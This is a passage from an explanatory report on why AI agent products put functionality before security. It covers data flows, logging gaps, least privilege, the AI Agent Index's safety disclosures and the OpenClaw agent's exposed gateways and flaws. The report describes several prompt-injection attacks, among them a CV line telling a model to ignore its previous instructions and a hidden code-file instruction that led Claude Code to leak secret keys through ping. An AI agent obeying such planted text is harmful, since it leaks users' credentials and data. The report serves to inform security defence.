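# Why AI agent products often put functionality before security, and why organisations cannot see where agents send their data

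## How data moves through an AI agent, and what it takes to secure and watch it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software, with limited human involvement. A chatbot returns text to its user, while an agent can also open a mailbox, query a database, change a file or send a message, and may take dozens of these steps on a single request. The developer is the company that makes the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that runs it on its own data, and usually has to answer to customers and regulators for what happens to that data.

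In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries warn that organisations often give agents overly broad permissions, and that long reasoning chains and large amounts of contextual data make thorough logging difficult. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The eight cases below, which include products, a connection standard, a breach and studies of monitoring, can be used to test explanations for why security gets low priority. Each may support or weaken an explanation, since a weak default may reflect a commercial choice or the lack of a better design at the time.

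### The parts of an agent

The agencies describe an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The list should also include credentials, because most tools are useless without them.

The model only produces text. A program around it supplies a description of each available tool. When the model outputs a request in the right format, for instance to fetch the record of customer 4471, the program runs the request and adds the result to the context window, the text the model works from at its next step. This request is called a tool call. Memory consists of notes that the program saves and later puts back into the context window. The credentials are usually access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another service on behalf of a person or an organisation.

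Developers increasingly connect tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The review also explains that older access rules suit agents badly because they tie permission to a logged-in user and a particular operation. With an agent, the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be separate parties. This separation revives an old weakness called the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something the requester had no right to do.

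### One customer email, followed through

Suppose a software company lets an agent handle customer mail, and a customer writes to dispute an invoice. The agent reads the message in Microsoft's Exchange Online, looks up the customer's record in Salesforce, sends both to a model that an outside company hosts, and posts a summary in Slack for the account team.

| Step | Data that moves | Credential in use |
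|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Message text, sender and attachments, from the mailbox to the agent | Token that an employee granted for the support mailbox |
| Look up the customer | Contact details, contract and payment history, from Salesforce to the agent | Token of an account set up for software integrations |
| Call the model | Email, customer record and instructions, from the agent to the model's provider; a reply and a summary come back | Key of the deployer, or of the developer if it hosts the agent |
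| Post the summary | A few sentences, from the agent to a Slack channel | Token of the agent's Slack app |

The table simplifies the third step. The model needs the email in its context window before it can request the customer's record, so the program normally calls the model more than once, and the provider receives the email each time.

### What four kinds of monitoring would record

An access log is a service's own record of who opened what. Microsoft's guide to investigating compromised accounts describes a mailbox log entry that identifies each opened message, along with the user, client software, IP address and session. This covers activity in the mailbox well, but not what happens to messages after they are copied out of it. If a desktop mail program copies a whole folder, the log records only the folder, and Microsoft tells investigators to assume that the intruder has everything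 in it, because nobody can audit what happens to the copy once the computer goes offline. Similarly, the mailbox log doesn't show what happens to an email once it is in an agent's context window.

For the customer lookup, Salesforce lists the fields in its log of API calls (requests from other software), including the user, connected app, record type, query, number of rows, response size and time. No listed field shows the returned values or where they go next. The access log for the model call belongs to the model's provider, so the deployer gets only what the provider chooses to share.

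Slack's log is less useful for this purpose. According to Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*, each entry records the actor, the action, the thing acted on, the place and, if an app triggered the event, the app. The log is available only to customers on an Enterprise plan, covers only some events and does "not enable monitoring of message content". Channel members can still read the summary, but the audit entry has no place for the Salesforce query behind it. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* shows an extra note for Slackbot, the company's own assistant, that names the acting agent and gives a channel and message reference. This is a step towards the missing link, but the documentation describes it only for Slackbot.

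A network monitor watches traffic between machines. All four steps would normally run over encrypted web connections, and Zeek, a widely used monitor, does not natively recognise web requests inside encryption, according to its documentation. It instead logs details of the connection, with fields for the time, the addresses at both ends, the encryption version and the server name. An analyst could learn from these that the agent's machine contacted Microsoft, Salesforce, the model provider and Slack, and when, but could not see the content. Organisations can decrypt some of their own traffic. NIST's *Now Available*, a notice from the US standards institute, introduces a guide to doing this for application servers inside data centres that the organisation controls. If the developer hosts the agent in its own cloud, traffic between the agent and the other services may never cross the deployer's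 network.

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools do examine content. Microsoft's DLP product looks for keywords and number patterns, validates them, searches for supporting terms nearby and applies machine learning. It covers email, files and Microsoft's own chat service, and the deployer can extend it to other companies' cloud apps and web traffic to AI services. In the example, it could check the incoming email, but it could check the Salesforce lookup, the model call and the Slack post only if the deployer had extended it to those routes. When content matches a rule, the tool logs the event and can show the text around the match, raise an alert or block the transfer.

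Data loss prevention (DLP) software would probably flag a card number copied into Slack, but it might miss a sentence such as "they have stopped paying and may be going under", even though that is the most sensitive thing in the record. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in agent systems, annotators found usable sensitive content in 100 of 200 outputs. A search for exact matches had found nothing in 12 of those 100. This is only a rough guide to how much commercial DLP would miss, because commercial products do more than exact matching.

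The agent's own log is the best place to record this data, because the program that runs the agent handles every tool call and every prompt. The log can store the email, the record, the text sent to the model and the summary that came back, in order. Engineers call the linked record of one task a trace and each timed step in it a span. How much the log stores depends on the product and its settings. The six agencies note that these logs grow large and repetitive, and that tools may do part of their work outside what the agent's monitoring covers. A log with full content also contains another copy of the customer's payment history, which needs protection.

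### Where the link between record and message breaks

An investigator may want to trace which customer data went into the Slack message. Exchange identifies the email by a message ID, Salesforce identifies the query by a request ID, and Slack gives its audit event its own ID, but none of the three companies' documentation describes an identifier shared by all three. The investigator can still match records by time and account, which works if the agent handled only one complaint that hour. If it handled fifty in parallel through the same integration account, the investigator would have to guess which records belong together.

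A good agent log fixes that part by recording that customer 4471's record entered the context window and that the agent posted the message shortly afterwards. The trail still breaks inside the model call, where the instructions, email and customer record go in together and nothing in the output marks which input each new sentence drew on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, separates what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and from what evidence supports it. An event log establishes the sequence of events, but it cannot by itself show that the payment history shaped the summary, since the model might have written the same sentence from the email alone.

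Researchers have tried to trace model output back to its sources afterwards. For *LMLineage*, a system from Lenovo's security laboratory, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared 71 sentences of model output with the source texts. Two standard measures of word overlap fell below the usual thresholds for copied text on at least 67 of them. That figure probably overstates how often the measures missed a source, because some sentences may have come from the model's own knowledge and so should have no match. LMLineage compares meaning instead of wording, and it identified the right type of source (the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself) for 66 to 79 per cent of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. This is useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but it falls well short of proving whether a particular customer's data reached a particular channel.

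The cautious alternative is to assume that everything in the context window reached the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from organisations including Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls this the only safe assumption at present when a model combines several sources. The paper adds that every piece of data soon carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. In the example, every message the agent wrote after opening the Salesforce record would count as customer data, including "ticket closed".

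### Prompt injection

The single stream of text that prevents tracing also exposes agents to attack. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads as data ends up working as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. Without accessing the system directly, a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

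David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some passages as data and train models to give the developers' instructions priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary between data and instructions, and David C expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

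*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model, though it accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. The paper also notes that strictly separating instructions from retrieved text is difficult, because useful agents have to follow some instructions they find along the way, such as those in software documentation. A rule against following anything in retrieved text would prevent agents from doing much of what people want them for.

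In the customer example, the disputed-invoice email could contain a sentence asking the agent to look up ten other accounts and include their details in the reply. The sender has no access to Salesforce, but the agent does. The same position paper describes a demonstrated attack of this type on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hidden instruction in a code file led the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them to an outside server inside an internet address lookup. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, a connection test that triggers such a lookup.

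### Least privilege, and why agents get more

If nobody can reliably stop an agent from following a planted instruction, much of its security depends on what it can do. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, the invoice agent could read only one customer's record and post to only one channel, so a planted request for ten other accounts would fail even if the agent tried to carry it out.

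Organisations have rarely applied the rule task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work and explains that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. The rule is easier to apply to ordinary software. A phone app, for example, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas a general-purpose agent's task depends on what the user types next.

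*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, the code-hosting service. A user connects a coding assistant with a common type of broad-access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40, of which 16 can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Researchers have reported an attack that exploited this excess access, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to copy out the contents of private ones. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. But it would also block requests the user might make next, such as fixing a failing build, which requires writing code, or working in a different repository.

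The deployer can give an agent narrow permissions at first and have it ask for each extension. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a check that almost always ends in approval gives limited protection. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that instead gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at the start.

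Excess access is also common where no agent is involved. Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that accounts in one vendor's cloud analysis used 1 per cent of their permissions, and that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. The same practice carries over to agents, with the added risk that outsiders can use a single sentence to steer an agent that has this access. But agents may also make excess access easier to avoid. Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out the required permissions when the work begins, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes from its tests that this is feasible. Parkinson and colleagues caution that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad.

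### Permitted, recorded, traceable

Arguments about agent security often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether an action was permitted, whether anyone recorded it, and whether the records show where the data went.

All four steps in the invoice example were permitted in the sense that each service accepted the agent's token. Surapani and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the right person must also have delegated that particular action for that particular task. They propose keeping two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow, and checking both at each tool call. Most access control uses only the first map. It determines whether access is granted but doesn't control what happens to the data afterwards. Information flow control aims to cover the second map by labelling data and enforcing rules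 on where labelled data may go.

Recording what an agent does is separate from controlling what it may do. In the agencies' purchasing case, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records every action under a trusted identity, so the actions look legitimate, which delays detection. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, which would at least preserve the text that triggered the agent's actions.

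Even then, the third question can remain unanswered. Suppose the Slack channel in the example includes two outside contractors, and the customer later asks the company who has received her payment history. Salesforce's log shows that the integration account fetched it, and the agent's log shows that it went to the model provider. Whether the contractors received any of it depends on whether the model used it in its three-sentence summary, so an employee would have to read the message and judge.

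## What the makers of thirty agents disclose about safety

A company would want to know how the developer tested an agent and what records the product keeps before connecting it to its mailbox and customer records. The AI Agent Index, a public database run by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other institutions, shows how much of this a buyer can learn from public sources. Its 2025 edition covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers built the index and concludes that most developers share little about safety or evaluations. This is indirect evidence about developers' priorities, because a company may do more than it publishes.

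### How the researchers built the index

The researchers found 95 candidate products by searching with language models, and checked the list against existing directories. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals by making at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle more than one narrow kind of task. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and either popular or made by a prominent company. The final 30 comprise 12 chat products with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses set up agents for their workflows. These rules favour large developers and exclude agents for a single field such as law, so the results may not hold for the rest of the market.

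The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from the price and the legal owner to stop controls and outside testing, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven of them each took particular fields across all the products, and another reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public material, such as documentation, demos and policies. They opened accounts to look at some of the interfaces but ran no experiments. "None found" in an entry therefore means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed the feature doesn't exist.

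On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23 per cent of the companies replied at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. The low response makes the blanks in the entries somewhat more credible, because a company could easily have pointed out a published safety test that the researchers had missed. But that period included Christmas and New Year, and companies did not have to answer.

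### What developers publish about testing

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover built-in protections, isolation of the agent from other systems (sandboxing), the risks the developer assessed, its internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. In the version of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* presented at a conference in June 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across 30 products, or 56 per cent.

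That total slightly overstates the problem, because a blank under known incidents may mean that nothing has gone wrong. The researchers list incidents or reported concerns for five of the thirty products, so up to 25 of the blanks could be harmless. Without those 25, about 110 of the 210 entries would still be empty.

An earlier count found 133 blanks, made up of 41 of 96 entries for chat products, 67 of 104 for business platforms and 25 of 40 for browser agents. The paper swaps the labels on the last two figures, but 13 business platforms with eight fields each make 104 entries. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, repeats the error and names browser agents as the type with the most gaps. The two rates are almost equal, at 64 per cent for business platforms and 63 per cent for browser agents.

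The gaps are widest for test results. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers of 18 products do, however, run programmes for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The online index lists 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count depends on the standard used, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated safety document.

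Testing the agent itself matters because tests of the underlying model leave out the tools, memory and permissions that a product adds. A model that refuses every harmful request in a chat window might still follow an instruction in a customer's email once it is connected to Salesforce.

Staufer and colleagues contrast the missing safety results with the nine products whose developers report capability benchmarks. They see a weak form of "safety washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles but little evidence. The benchmark figure gives this little support, because developers have published capability results for nine products and internal safety results for five, so most publish neither.

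The contrast is larger between the safety fields and the rest of the index. Of the 227 blanks in the online version, about 92 are outside the safety fields, where they make up 8 per cent of entries. Many of the entries there are facts that any seller would publish, such as the product's name and website. Buyers therefore don't routinely get evidence of safety testing with the rest of the product information. The comparison doesn't measure how developers divide their budgets between features and security.

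The eight fields also leave out compliance standards, which businesses commonly ask about. The researchers found at least one for 25 of the 30 products, such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. They file these standards under company accountability, so they don't reduce the number of blank safety fields. For a deployer worried about customer records, such a report may be more useful than an evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. However, these audits mostly examine a company's general controls, such as which staff can reach the data, and wouldn't normally show whether a planted sentence can redirect an agent.

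### What users and websites can see

Ten of the 30 products give users a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with the model's written reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. For many of the business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can see a trace of each run. Twelve products offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Four products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) have no documented way to stop an agent, although all four can run without supervision.

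These counts are only a rough guide to what a deployer could reconstruct after a leak, because a trace on the user's screen is different from an audit log that the organisation controls. OpenAI states on its help page that ChatGPT Agent's browsing history and screenshots stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. If an employee had already cleared the chat, an investigator would need another copy. The usage field is an even rougher guide. Claude Code's entry there records that the user can see how much of the context window is in use, but this doesn't show whose data is in it. However, some platforms may describe their logs only to paying customers, in which case the index understates what deployers can see.

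Outside websites may also hold part of the record, if they can recognise an agent. A site usually identifies a visitor's software from the request's IP address and its user-agent string, a line that names the browser or program. Developers of seven products publish stable strings and address ranges that a site can check. Six products instead send strings like those of Google's Chrome browser from the user's own connection or a similar household one, so that their requests look like a person's. Browser Use, a product in the index, is marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

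This affects the deployer as well as the website. Suppose an employee's agent enters a customer's details in a supplier's web form. The supplier's log would show an ordinary browser at the employee's IP address, so neither company could tell from the log whether a person or an agent had sent the details.

ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the AI Agent Index that signs its web requests. OpenAI signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from an OpenAI address. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, whereas anyone can copy a user-agent string. According to the index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the requests can still carry a string like Chrome's, so a site has to check the signature to recognise the agent. In July 2026, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, a page in the network company Cloudflare's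 directory of bots, still listed the agent as verified.

A signature proves which product sent a request, but not where the data in the request came from. In the Cambridge press release, Staufer says that website operators "can no longer distinguish" people, legitimate agents and scrapers. That fits the six products that imitate ordinary browsers, but it is too broad overall, because some requests are signed and seven products have published identifiers.

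### Comet and ChatGPT Agent

Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent eight days later. Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, while ChatGPT Agent works from a chat window. Both operate websites for users, so they have to read pages that may contain planted instructions. The AI Agent Index's entries for Comet and ChatGPT Agent show how differently the two companies handled and documented this risk.

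| | Comet | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Approval by the user | No approval step seen | Needed for some steps, such as paying |
| Isolation | None documented | Runs on a remote virtual computer |
| Internal safety results | None found | Several, including prompt injection |
| Outside testing | None found | SecureBio, on biological risks |
| Identity in web requests | Reportedly the same string as Chrome, from the user's own IP address | Cryptographic signature |
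| Trace of actions | Visible to the user | Visible to the user |

The autonomy scale describes the user's role. At level 2 the user and the agent share the work, at level 4 the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck, and at level 5 the user can only watch. The researchers couldn't decide between levels 4 and 5 for Comet because it never asked for their approval while they used it. They didn't test it systematically, so it may ask in situations they didn't encounter. According to the paper, Comet's users can't easily intervene once a task has begun, but according to the index entry, they can pause or stop it at any time. Both can be true if users can stop the agent but can't correct what it is doing.

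Perplexity has worked on the problem despite the lack of published results. It has published research on defences against prompt injection and built protections into Comet, and it runs a programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Even so, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet could follow text on a web page as a command. Another attack used a crafted link to extract data from services the user had connected. The index lists no known incidents for ChatGPT Agent, which could reflect a safer design or less effort by outsiders to break it.

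OpenAI's disclosures are long but address only some of a deployer's concerns. They include tests of hallucination, bias, hacking ability and biological knowledge, but SecureBio's outside testing covered only biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists connections to sources such as Google Drive among the agent's features. A company considering such a connection would care most about the prompt injection tests, but OpenAI ran those on internal datasets, so outsiders can't repeat them.

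OpenAI had approval steps, a remote computer and signed requests in place by the end of 2025, so technical impossibility can't explain why a competing product lacked them. The tradeoffs may differ between products, however. Comet runs in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to many services, and moving it to a remote machine would lose some of that convenience. OpenAI also makes its own models, which lets it coordinate protections across the whole product.

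Perplexity and OpenAI are closer on whether agents must follow websites' rules. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user works like a human assistant and needn't follow it. The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT quotes OpenAI as saying the rules "may not apply" when a user has asked for the page. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025 because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and then sued.

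### Breeze and the customer's share of the work

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Breeze Agents let businesses automate work on the records they keep in it. HubSpot supplies the templates, the program that runs the agents and a protective layer for the models, which come from OpenAI. The business fills in the template, sets the agent's permissions, decides which actions need approval and chooses what starts a run.

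Approval is on by default when a customer creates an agent, but ordinary configuration can remove this protection. An agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can work in the background without approval, and Staufer and colleagues place it at level 5.

A customer might set an agent to update records whenever an email arrives, with no approval step. If an instruction planted in an email then makes the agent alter the wrong accounts, HubSpot can blame the customer's settings, and the customer can blame HubSpot's defences against prompt injection. OpenAI's tests of the model wouldn't have covered this combination of tools and triggers. HubSpot may not have tested it either, since the researchers note that the company may have only a partial view of how customers use their agents. The finished agent may therefore go untested unless the customer tests it.

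Breeze may be able to cause more outside harm than Staufer and colleagues suggest. They regard its focus on internal databases and business tools as a natural limit on such harm, but Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's rating, lists connections to outside systems such as Notion and Zapier as part of the default configuration. Either way, a deployer's main worry may be damage to the customer database.

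HubSpot's public evidence consists mainly of certifications and named frameworks. Its *Breeze Agents* page covers 14 agents and lists the same three sets of security guidance for each, without test results. HubSpot discloses that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into the product, but the researchers found no published method or findings. The page also has a data flow diagram for each agent, which helps a company decide whether to buy. The diagram shows where data is supposed to go, but an investigator would need a log to find out which records went to the model on a particular day. HubSpot promises elsewhere that customers can "know exactly how your data is being used", which would require that kind of log.

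Seven of the 13 business platforms describe protections that customers can set up but document no sandboxing. Protections are also optional modules in AgentKit, OpenAI's product for building agents, although they are built into ChatGPT Agent. A missing built-in protection may therefore mean that the developer expects customers to configure one.

### Claude Code and the limits of disclosure

Claude Code's entry had information in all eight safety fields, and Staufer and colleagues print it as their example of thorough documentation. But Claude Code also leaked secret keys in the attack described earlier, which shows that a developer can disclose a great deal and still ship a product with a serious weakness.

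The entry also shows that a field can be filled without much evidence about the agent itself. For assessed risks, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks, it refers to the safety document for Opus 4.5, the model behind the agent. That document covers more than chat, since it includes a section on agentic misuse and an outside benchmark of attacks on tool use. But under the researchers' own guide, evaluations of a model alone don't count as evaluations of an agent. If the researchers had applied that rule more strictly, they might have left some of these fields blank.

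The entry's details about how the product behaves are more useful to a deployer. Claude Code starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or runs commands. Users can switch on a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses those commands can reach, as well as a mode that approves actions automatically. A security team could use this information to choose settings even without a published test score.

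A developer with eight blanks may still have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or may share them only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. The index is therefore weak evidence that developers neglect security, but much stronger evidence that buyers who rely on public information can't tell which developers have tested their agents thoroughly.

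### Changes since the cutoff

In June 2026, the online AI Agent Index still listed the same 30 products, and its *Further Details* page described it as a snapshot of 31 December 2025, with corrections accepted at any time. The online version has 227 empty fields, up from 198 in the first version of the paper, so the revisions show no net gain in disclosure. The revisions can't show what developers have published since the cutoff, because the researchers haven't issued a new edition.

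At least one of the products has changed. Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026), an article on a software vendor's site, reports that HubSpot added approval controls in March. Administrators can now require a review before an agent writes to a customer record, or exempt chosen kinds of changes.

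## OpenClaw: a personal agent that spread before it was secured

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that one programmer started as a personal project. It spread to tens of thousands of computers in early 2026, a few weeks after the AI Agent Index's cutoff. Its code is public, so outsiders could read its default settings and test attacks on their own copies instead of relying on what a company chose to publish.

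### How it spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first code for OpenClaw in November 2025. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw a few days later. Use grew rapidly in the same week. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, reports that the number of copies Censys could see rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

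By May, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. It was the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). Stars measure interest better than use, since people can star a program without running it.

A user installs OpenClaw on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a language model and writes to it through a messaging app such as Telegram. A program called the gateway runs all the time, receives the messages and passes them to the agent. The agent can read and write files, run shell commands (anything the user could type at a command line) and use the email, calendar and other accounts it has credentials for. It keeps notes in text files, so it remembers the user's preferences, and it can start work on a schedule. Someone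 on a train could ask it to find last month's receipts on a computer at home, enter them in a spreadsheet and email the result to an accountant.

Add-ons called skills extend what OpenClaw can do. A skill is mainly a set of written instructions for a task, but its author can include programs too. The agent can install skills from public catalogues and change its own code.

All of this requires broad access, and OpenClaw does little to divide that access. An operating system keeps programs apart and checks each request for a protected file. Pirch and colleagues explain that many agents of this type instead run the model, tools, memory and file access at the same level of trust. Some safety rules are only sentences in the agent's instructions, which later text can override. MITRE (2026), a US organisation that catalogues attack techniques, investigated reported incidents in early February and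 stressed that OpenClaw can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

### Counting the exposed gateways

The gateway also serves a control panel, a web page where the owner manages the agent. According to Censys, the project's documentation recommended using an encrypted tunnel to reach it from another machine. Many owners instead put the panel directly on the internet.

Most of the counts of exposed OpenClaw instances come from two companies, Censys and SecurityScorecard. Censys searched for the title of the panel's web page. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, searched for the same title and then for the panel's icon, and published the results in *Beyond the Hype* (2026). The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported a higher figure from SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's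 OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used newer Censys data.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | 21,639 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Page title | 24,034 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Panel icon | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in The Register | Later total from its scans | More than 135,000 |
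| 31 March | Censys, in CyberDesserts | Response to a live probe | 63,070 |

Some of the increase was real growth, but the counting methods also differed. Censys's January search covered panels titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control", the title of 22 per cent of the panels in SecurityScorecard's title data. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were on only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's page also has inconsistencies. The three largest shares in its breakdown of addresses by hosting company add up to more than 100 per cent. The figures show that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable, but they do not support a precise total.

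Censys found that most of the panels it saw still required an access token, so a stranger who found one of the 135,000 exposed panels would usually have needed a stolen token or a software flaw to get in. SecurityScorecard's summary describes the exposed panels as having "full system access", which refers to what an intruder could do once inside.

CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell sharply after February and credits public warnings and changes by some owners. Part of the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 may reflect the change of scanner. The March figure is still nearly three times Censys's own January count.

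### Local by default, with exceptions

The two companies disagree about why so many gateways were reachable. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw accepted connections from every network "out of the box", but Censys says that by default it accepted connections only from the machine it ran on.

The code supports Censys's account for ordinary installations. In late January, the project's built-in security check already treated the gateway as local-only unless the user had changed the setting. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a code review sympathetic to the project, finds the same default in the command that starts the gateway, in a version from early February. The reviewer acknowledges that older versions may have been less strict, but the January code shows that the local default was in place before most people installed OpenClaw.

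SecurityScorecard's statement is correct for Docker installations of OpenClaw, which are common. Docker packages software in a container, a sealed environment with its own network connection. A gateway that listens only inside its container cannot be reached even from the host computer, so the project's Docker configuration made the gateway listen on all networks. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, this could expose the control panel to the internet.

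Reverse proxies, which receive web requests and forward them to another program, caused a separate problem. Owners use them to reach a home server from outside. The gateway gave special trust to connections from its own machine, including automatic approval of new devices. If the proxy ran on that machine, every visitor's request reached the gateway from a local address, so the gateway could treat a stranger as the owner. The forwarded request included the visitor's real address, but the gateway didn't use it to withdraw this trust.

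Jamieson O'Reilly wrote a fix dated 26 January, and Steinberger added to it (O'Reilly, 2026, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*). The gateway now treated a forwarded connection as local only if the owner had listed the proxy as trusted. It refused a connection from an unlisted proxy if the owner had also turned authentication off. O'Reilly and Steinberger describe the old behaviour as a potential authentication bypass, so it wouldn't have opened every gateway behind a proxy.

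An exposed gateway could therefore result from the Docker default, a faulty proxy or an owner's deliberate choice. None of the counts separates these causes, so they can't show how much of the exposure was the project's fault.

### The link that stole a token

A gateway that accepted only local connections was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that SecurityScorecard lists with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. If the owner clicked an attacker's link containing a false gateway address, the control panel in the owner's browser sent its access token to the attacker, who could then take full control of the agent. Blocking outside connections didn't prevent this, because the attack went through the owner's browser, which could already reach the gateway.

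The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, along with two other serious flaws, one in the Mac app and one that let commands escape the Docker sandbox. A company that hosts its own agent can fix it for every customer at once, but OpenClaw's owners had to install the update themselves because Steinberger had no control over their computers. In data SecurityScorecard published eleven days after the release, 78 per cent of the panels still had the Clawdbot or Moltbot name, which suggests that they ran versions without the fix.

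Pirch and colleagues report that by late April the public list of OpenClaw flaws had passed 100, including 5 rated critical and 41 rated high in severity. The total is high partly because OpenClaw was famous and its code was public, so many people were looking for flaws.

### Skills from strangers

A malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a software flaw, because once the user or the agent installs it, its programs run with much of the agent's access. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that the group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue, all uploaded within a few days. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Later that month VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills.

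Scanners can examine the programs inside a skill, but its written description is harder to check. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model reads this description and chooses which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or task. A reviewer can't list in advance everything the skill will do, and by May the various catalogues offered more than a million skills.

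Pirch and colleagues propose that skills declare their permissions, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill couldn't read email. But they warn that users may grant skills too many permissions.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

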